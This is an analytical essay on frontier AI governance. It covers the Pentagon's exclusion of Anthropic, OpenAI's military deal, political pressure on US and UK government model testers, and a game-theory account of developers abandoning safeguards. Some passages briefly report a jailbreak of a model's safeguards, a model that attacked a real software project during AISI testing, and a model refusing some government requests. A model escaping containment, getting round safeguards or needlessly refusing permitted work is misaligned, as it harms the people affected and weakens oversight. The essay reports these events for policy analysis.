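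Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates its product, whatever the motive, because it acknowledges training restrictions into Claude. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in the California case. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop things like sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product.

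The two courts' rulings on what counts as a supply chain risk are compatible because the two laws define the term differently, but their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's criticism was a substantial reason for the ban. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Perhaps both are right, and the Pentagon would have dropped Claude over the contract term alone but did everything beyond that as punishment. But Hegseth made both formal determinations on the same day, in the same dispute, so it would be a little strange if only one was retaliation.

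For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' Pentagon work, but other agencies can use it. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, around the time its 180-day deadline for removing them expired. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the matter was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words support the opposite reading. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

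### Who should decide how an army uses AI

In the Pentagon's view, the dispute was about who decides how the military can use AI. It appealed to democratic control, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive. The Pentagon also said it did not want the uses Anthropic had forbidden. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

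The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Having to do that during a missile attack would be alarming. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. None of this amounts to sabotage, but a commander could reasonably ask what the model might refuse next, and nobody can fully answer that by inspecting it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in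 May.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) made a moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses and leaving the armed forces uncertain about what they have bought.

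Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. This is a judgment about what the model can do, like an engineer's refusal to certify a bridge for tanks, and not a claim to command the military. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. For example, American law often allows agencies to buy location records from data brokers. A few analysts could use those records to study a few hundred people, but an AI model could assemble profiles of millions, and every step might be lawful. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit with a similar argument that existing law is inadequate, in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

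Anthropic also denied wanting a veto. It said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If officials really had no interest in the two forbidden uses, the clauses would have done little to restrict them.

Both sides have a strong case, but mostly on different questions. The Pentagon had good reasons to want a supplier without such limits, and even Lin agreed that it could choose one. But those reasons do not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not buy software from Anthropic.

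### A company's usage limits as a form of governance

This conflict reversed the usual roles in permission-based governance, with a private company's contract terms restricting what the state could do. The state could avoid those terms by buying elsewhere, just as a developer can avoid testing by no longer supplying its models.

Even before the quarrel, Anthropic had little means of enforcing its limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that the national security version of Claude assigned to them, and the scoring software could not block anything. The company also could not alter or switch off a model already in use. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from the press. In June 2026, when an interviewer asked Amodei about an American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, he said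 Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with it. He added that such a use would not have violated the company's limits, which were narrow.

Anthropic's conditions carried weight mainly because of its position as a supplier. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, so the Pentagon had some reason to tolerate them. But by January 2026 the Pentagon had also arranged to use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Leaving Anthropic still took about six months of work, including removing its models from Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that the military uses, but this was an inconvenience for the Pentagon rather than a serious deterrent.

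A developer could train its model to refuse forbidden tasks, so that its limits no longer depend on the customer's honesty. Under the September ruling, however, such training can justify excluding the developer. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to worry because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". A company that wants government business and limits on government conduct therefore runs the least risk of exclusion if it cannot enforce those limits. Henderson warned that future contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

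### The agreement that replaced Anthropic's

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. According to OpenAI's published account, the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but the company kept three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions about people. OpenAI would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters, and keep security-cleared employees involved. The contract language on weapons and surveillance referred to existing law and Pentagon policy. In early March, after a public outcry, OpenAI added a clause prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

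In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in the OpenAI deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said as "straight up lies". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his judgement should be discounted somewhat. The more serious objection is that a limit which follows existing law adds little to it. A promise to obey the law still allows the bulk purchase of personal data if the law does. Much of the restraint on autonomous weapons also comes from a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI answered that the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it.

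OpenAI's terms look better than Anthropic's in one respect, because a company that runs its own filters in its own cloud can notice forbidden uses and perhaps stop them, which Anthropic could not do. But that is very close to the power Michael said he feared Anthropic having, the ability to interfere with a model during an operation. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted more technical control from OpenAI than it had cited as a danger in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon may have accepted this because OpenAI agreed in principle that the law should set the boundary. It may also have mattered that OpenAI had not criticized the Pentagon in the press.

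Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. If every capable supplier had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon could not have avoided them by switching suppliers. But then a handful of companies would have been setting military policy for an elected government, which is what the Pentagon complained about. Limits passed by Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, without letting companies set military policy.

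### Why safety testing continued

Political conflict between a developer and its government does not always spread to their whole relationship. Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI continued even after offices in the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March. CAISI had renegotiated the agreement by May.

One likely reason is that testing didn't require either side to give way on the disputed clauses. Anthropic could let CAISI test a model for dangerous capabilities without accepting the model's use in autonomous weapons, and the government could read the results without giving Anthropic any say over the military. The two supply chain laws also concern what the government buys, and CAISI was not buying anything. Trump's order was broader, and an official who took "all use of Anthropic's technology" literally could have stopped the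 testing too, but Lin's injunction suspended the order from early April.

The government was also strongly interested in Anthropic's newest model. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would provide Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials from several agencies, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with the White House. News outlets reported around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so the dispute did not end all cooperation even within the department that had started it.

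The injunction and Mythos came less than two weeks apart, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The injunction removed an obstacle to testing but did not require anyone to test. Mythos gave officials a reason to want the tests, but without the injunction they might still have hesitated to defy a presidential order.

The agreement's survival shows that voluntary testing can outlast a bitter political dispute when both sides still want something from it. A developer less useful to the government might have lost its agreement, and nothing in a voluntary agreement would have prevented that. Politics still affected both CAISI and Anthropic soon afterward, through the removal of CAISI's director and limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models.

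## Government testers whose access depends on politics

Government testing can weaken even when the tester and the developer cooperate. Britain's AISI worked closely with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but that September the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from it. CAISI, the American centre, had agreements with more developers than ever, but in June White House officials told it to stop publishing its findings.

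### Britain's dependence on American companies

AISI is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. But its funding does not guarantee that it will have models to test. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships with the companies". Nearly all of those companies are American, and Britain is not home to any major developer, according to The Indian Express. The American government can therefore cut off AISI's supply of models by pressuring the companies.

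In September 2025 the British and American governments committed to "advancing the partnership" between AISI and CAISI, including exchanging staff and improving their understanding of the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Nine months later the United States restricted foreign access to two models that AISI had helped to test.

### The June export restrictions

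The two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks some of Fable's safeguards and was available only to selected organizations. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

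The government used export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners within the country. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic complied the same day, although the legal basis was unsettled. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that lawmakers designed export controls for goods, software and information that cross a border, whereas Anthropic's models stay in the United States and foreigners use them over the internet.

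The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help people find weaknesses in software. According to Reddie, the information came from an Amazon researcher through the company's chief executive. Anthropic looked at a demonstration and thought it showed very little, because the technique had turned up a few minor weaknesses that were already public and that other available models could find without a jailbreak.

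AISI, the US government and several private organizations had tested Fable before its launch. They had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of tasks. Taken literally, the order barred AISI's British staff from a model they had just examined.

In the House of Lords four days later, a minister said that AISI had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to both models before release. That access did not settle what AISI could test next. A peer answered that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off foreigners, and that the White House had gone from no regulation of AI to "100% control", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

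The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, and that Anthropic could release Fable 5 widely and restore Mythos 5 to approved American organizations. To end the dispute, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to a summary on ITPro. The government therefore had better access to Anthropic's models after the dispute than before it.

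AISI also resumed work and was testing Mythos 5 in July, according to a later post on its website (AISI 2026). The June order interrupted Britain's work only briefly, but it showed every developer how fast the US government could act against a model it was worried about.

### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and did not give it to AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The article cites the Financial Times as reporting that similar American organizations had received the model. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

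AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. That restriction alone does not explain why AISI lacked access, because Anthropic had found a way to let AISI test Mythos 5 in July, when general access to that model was also limited to approved American organizations.

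De Zoete stressed that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and that its "trusted relationships" let it examine models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to the letter quoted in Mint. Focusing on such models is sensible for an institute that cannot test everything, since a small update to a model AISI already knows may not deserve weeks of work. But AISI can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 was a small update unless it tests the model or takes Anthropic's word for it.

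The White House's role became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connects the request to these three models.

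A senior American official explained to Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". There is some sense in this, because a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software will find some in government networks, and officials would like to repair those before more people have the model.

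This reason justifies going first, but not keeping AISI out until launch. AISI loses little if the American review takes three days, but if the review lasts until the developer releases the model, AISI cannot test it before deployment. AISI could still use Opus 5.5 after launch as an ordinary customer, but it would be too late to ask for changes before the public had the model, and AISI would lack the versions with reduced safeguards that developers often give to government testers. If the model were restricted, like Mythos 5.1, AISI could not get access even as a customer.

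The security argument is also weaker for AISI than for most foreign organizations. AISI is part of a close ally's government and had handled earlier versions of the same models. British hospitals and ministries presumably run much of the same software as American ones, so American officials would often also want to repair the weaknesses that AISI found early.

The White House made a request and, as far as anyone has reported, did not issue an order. But three months after the June directive, OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to take the request seriously. They might have lost a month of sales or faced another export order if they had refused, and they lost only some goodwill in London by complying.

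### The reversal, and what nobody has confirmed

The dispute seems to have ended within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

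Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that month that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was "very confident" that this would continue because of conversations with the Americans. But he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Mint treats the absence of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was following the White House's request. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not given it as the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic did not confirm whether they withheld the three September models, and ministers never acknowledged that AISI had lost access more widely. The report of a reversal does not show that AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

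The American official's description of the policy is also hard to check. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, only weeks before the request became public. The US government may have finished with Astra first, in which case the policy was already in force and did not harm AISI. Officials may also have applied the policy less consistently than the quotation suggests.

The British public learned most of this from newspapers. In January a member of Parliament had asked whether AISI received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied in writing that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked the prime minister about the missing Mythos model. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes a reply about AI's dangers and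 benefits in general. Another committee of MPs, which was studying AI and work, complained that month that it had been trying to meet AISI since July (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

With so little public information, Parliament could not easily notice when the access stopped. De Zoete's letter was an improvement, but it came only after the access had stopped.

AISI's relationship with Anthropic survived. In October the two published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during AISI's tests in July. At the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking AI companies to work with AISI and offering them its help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Neither he nor the companies could promise that the White House would not object again. Even a British law giving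 AISI a right of access might force a developer to break either British or American law.

### The American agreements outlasted an executive order

No foreign government can easily disrupt the American centre's relationship with American developers, but the US government can change the centre at will because Congress has never given it permanent legal standing.

The centre began as part of President Biden's AI policy. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers to share safety data on advanced AI systems with the federal government. The US AI Safety Institute opened the following month within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2024 it made voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

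Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports. The revocation ended the obligation to share safety data, but the voluntary agreements survived. In May 2026 a spokesperson for the centre said both agreements were "ongoing" under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

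The continued testing is good evidence for people who favour voluntary arrangements, because the companies and the centre both had reasons to test without Biden's order. But the order was unusually easy to cancel. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, whereas only Congress can repeal a statute. The case shows that cooperation can outlast a weak obligation, but it is little evidence of how cooperation would compare with a legal requirement that is harder to remove.

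### A new name and some new duties

When Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that its primary role was "more or less the same". CAISI would still evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with companies and act as the industry's main contact in government.

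The new name alone is weak evidence of decline, since Britain had dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier. CAISI's duties changed more substantially. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and to look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. He also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

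A testing body is less convincing if it also has to lobby against foreign rules. If CAISI found that an American model was dangerous, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to justify the rules that CAISI is supposed to oppose. There is no sign that this has affected any particular evaluation, but it gives the centre a reason to prefer favourable findings about American models.

The following month, Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI a leading part in national security assessments of AI, a fairly generous role from an administration that had just denounced safety regulation. The plan also directed regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, according to Tom's Hardware.

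### More developers, fewer announcements

In April 2026, Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, became director of CAISI and lost the job after four days. Burns had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take it. The Washington Post reported that White House officials worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic while the administration was fighting the company over military uses of its model.

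Burns' removal shows that a political dispute can affect a testing body even when nobody disagrees about testing. It also shrinks the pool of possible directors. People who can evaluate frontier models often learned how at a frontier developer, and a candidate from such a company now has to consider whether the White House will be on good terms with that company in a few months.

On 5 May the new director, Chris Fall, announced the agreements that brought Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI into the programme. Voluntary testing in the United States now looked stronger than it ever had, with all the big American laboratories taking part and more than 40 evaluations finished.

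Then the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Later in May, Reuters noticed that the link led first to an error message and then to CAISI's general page, according to Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*. The department did not immediately explain why. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while finishing an executive order on AI and security. The agreements apparently stayed in force.

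A larger restriction followed when officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented the new executive order, according to the Journal's report in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

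The Journal's sources described a struggle over who should control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more. Some other officials were upset that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI took CAISI's side and discussed with officials how to preserve the centre's power. A company that defends its own examiner may sincerely value the work, and may also prefer a civilian centre it knows to a security agency it doesn't.

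### A voluntary process with an uncertain meaning

Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the order called for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before broad release, and promised that this would not become a "licensing regime" in practice.

The government acted before the process existed. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. The US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's executives told reporters the next day that the voluntary framework was not ready yet. The request came two weeks after the export order against Anthropic,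 so OpenAI had recently seen what the government might do to a company whose model alarmed it.

The framework that the White House finished in August tests only hacking ability, which leaves out biological weapons and most other dangers that CAISI had studied. It also applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). But testing before release matters more for open models, because no one can recall them once people have downloaded them, while OpenAI can add safeguards to a closed model after launch or switch it off.

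Accounts differ on how voluntary the new system is. CNBC reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the government's approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. If the sources are right, companies that began by letting the government look at their models had come to need its permission to share them. This might help explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 in September, although nobody has confirmed that.

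Outsiders cannot settle the question by reading the framework, because it is secret. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a letter in which prominent organizations from the left and the right asked for its release and warned that the public would probably lose trust without accountability. A framework that tests hacking ability may well contain details worth hiding, such as the exact tasks, which a developer could otherwise train a model to pass. The government seems to have much less reason to hide who takes part, what happens after a bad result, and whether a company may say no.

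### Closer to the White House

In October the centre changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI. Trump had directed the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The White House also sought more direct control of the centre. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross was already one of the centre's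 managers when it was told to stop publishing, and the instruction was less of an outside intervention than it had seemed in June.

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in as director. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's public reports had stopped.

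Most of this account comes from unnamed officials, some of whom were probably on the losing side of the argument. The AP, for example, relied on two former officials for the informal reporting. But the deleted web page, the vacant director's post and the missing publications do not depend on anyone's word.

Defenders of the move towards the White House think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which would be welcome given its small budget. The centre might also have more influence over a launch if its findings reached the president's advisers directly. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute those findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

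Informal reporting lines make the critics' worry harder to dismiss. When a law or published order specifies who supervises an agency, Congress knows whom to question about a suppressed finding. When supervision is informal, the Commerce Department can attribute the decision to the White House, which can reply that the centre belongs to Commerce.

### Whether testing without publication has broken down

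Testing an AI model can be useful even if the results are never published. The developer can fix weaknesses that the testers find, and officials can protect their own networks before the launch or ask the company to delay it. Any of these steps could keep a hospital, for example, from being hacked. As far as is publicly known, CAISI still does this work.

Secrecy can even improve this kind of work, because a public report on how a model broke into a network might help criminals, and companies may share more if they don't expect it to be published. CAISI probably never published all of its 40 evaluations anyway, because some covered unreleased models.

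But an unpublished evaluation can't help a hospital choose between two models or a member of Congress decide whether to vote for a licensing law, and researchers can't check its methods. The AP story compares this with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Carmakers have to care about those results partly because their customers see them.

Publication also protects the tester. If political appointees press a centre to soften a finding, outsiders can compare the new report with the centre's earlier public ones, and a sudden change of tone would raise questions. Officials who control an unpublished report can suppress it without anyone noticing.

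Britain's experience suggests that a government tester can publish some of its findings without compromising security. Although Mythos 5 was restricted and the containment failure was AISI's own, AISI published an incident report on the July tests in which the model attacked a real project, and later an analysis of the model's behaviour. The American centre could leave out the technical details and still publish which models it tested, for which dangers, and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

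The American arrangement has broken down as a form of public oversight, though it may be working well as a service to the government and the companies. The public can't tell, because the figure of 40 evaluations dates from May, before the restriction on publishing, and the number CAISI has completed since then isn't public. The developers and the White House know that number, but they also have the most to lose from an embarrassing result.

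## Commercial pressure and the loosening of promises

Commercial pressure can lead a developer to stop cooperating even when it has no quarrel with its government. Testing delays launches, safeguards turn away some paying customers, and safety research occupies people who could be building products. When rivals spend less on these things, a company may break its promise, revise it openly, or keep the wording but do less.

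Some Seoul signatories, such as Mistral AI, broke their promise to publish a safety framework by the deadline. Other breaches are trivial. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it introduced in September 2023. In the October 2024 entry, it acknowledged finishing one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. The extension was probably sensible, since rushed tests tend to be worse, but a company could deal with a serious breach in the same way.

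Outsiders have the most trouble noticing when a company keeps the wording of a promise but does less to fulfill it. A company that promises to test every model before release can keep that promise with two months of testing or two days. The Decoder noted that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The revised framework relies partly on automated tests, so the shorter reviews may not have been worse, but nobody could tell from reading the framework.

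### Why rivals stop cooperating

Game theory has a simple model of when rivals keep costly promises. Suppose two developers decide every year whether to maintain expensive safeguards or drop them. If both maintain them, each earns R. If both drop them, each earns P. If only one drops them, it earns T, because it launches sooner and wins customers, and its rival earns S. T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S. In any single year, each developer earns more by dropping its safeguards, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both kept them than if both dropped them.

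The prospect of future years can change this. Suppose each company maintains its safeguards until the other drops them, and after that neither ever restores them. Let d be the weight a company gives to next year's earnings relative to this year's, multiplied by the chance that the relationship continues. Cooperating forever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Defecting brings T this year and P in every later year, or T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation therefore lasts when

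d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If, for illustration, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, then a T of 8 gives a threshold of 2/6, or 0.33. Raising T, the prize for defecting, to 11 raises the threshold to 5/9, or 0.56. A company that gives next year a weight of 0.8 and sees a 90% chance that the relationship continues has a d of 0.72, so it cooperates in both cases. If the chance of continuing falls to 65%, d falls to 0.52. The company still cooperates when T is 8, but it defects when T is 11, because defecting is worth about 13.2 in total and cooperating only 12.5.

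The company in this example defects because the prize grew and the future became less certain, without anyone becoming less honest or caring less about safety. Both changes are plausible for frontier AI. The prize grows with the market, and a company that expects AI to build its own successors may think that whoever leads next year will stay ahead for good. A rival would then have little chance to retaliate.

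The formula omits S because it assumes that both companies start by cooperating and can see each other do it. S matters to a company that suspects its rival has already defected, since keeping its promise would then earn it 0 instead of 2.

The model leaves out a lot. There are more than two frontier developers, and one defector may be enough to undermine cooperation among the rest. Companies also have a poor view of each other's safeguards, so a developer that quietly cuts its testing might collect T for years before anyone responds. Companies choose how much testing to do, not just whether to do it. Some of their staff care about safety for its own sake, and some customers pay for it, which makes defecting less attractive. Even when d is high enough to make cooperation possible, it isn't guaranteed, because two companies that each expect the other to defect will both do so. Finally, the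 payoffs measure only the companies' own gains and losses, which would barely reflect a pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help. A stable arrangement between developers could therefore still leave everyone else in danger.

### How the White House signatories did

If the model is roughly right, we would expect companies to keep the promises that cost little or help sales, and neglect the expensive ones. The best available test is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined the 2023 commitments in July 2024.

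The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They then searched what each company had published up to 31 December 2024. A company got a point if its documents gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, such as "protect children", which leaves it unclear what a company must do.

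The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Scores varied even more between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
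|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir's score on securing weights as 0% in the text but 100% in one of the charts. The average is 17% with the first score and 23% with the second.

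The top score is also misleading. Many companies satisfied the commitment on marking sound and images only because they don't make models that produce either. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

The pattern fits the model fairly well. Every company published something about what its AI models can do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, or for red-teaming that covered all the dangers on the White House's list. Both take more work and could produce bad news.

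The low score for securing model weights is weaker evidence, since a company may have good reasons not to publish security details that could help thieves. Some signatories also train few models of their own. The low score for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses is harder to excuse, because a company has to advertise the reward to attract reports. Half of the signatories scored zero on this measure.

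Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they disclosed, so the 53% average is not the share of promises kept. A company that tested its models carefully but published nothing about it would get no points, even though the signatories had promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour, because companies might have done the same things without it.

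### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April 2025, allows the company to change its requirements in response to competitors. When announcing it, OpenAI said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

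OpenAI presented this as a response to shifts among frontier developers, and that makes some sense. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before but are just as burdensome.

The clause also resembles the strategy in the repeated game, because OpenAI would keep its safeguards until a rival dropped its own. A rival that knows this has less to gain by dropping its safeguards first. But in the game the punishment falls on the defector, whereas if OpenAI loosened its safeguards against biological weapons, much of the harm would fall on people who have nothing to do with either company.

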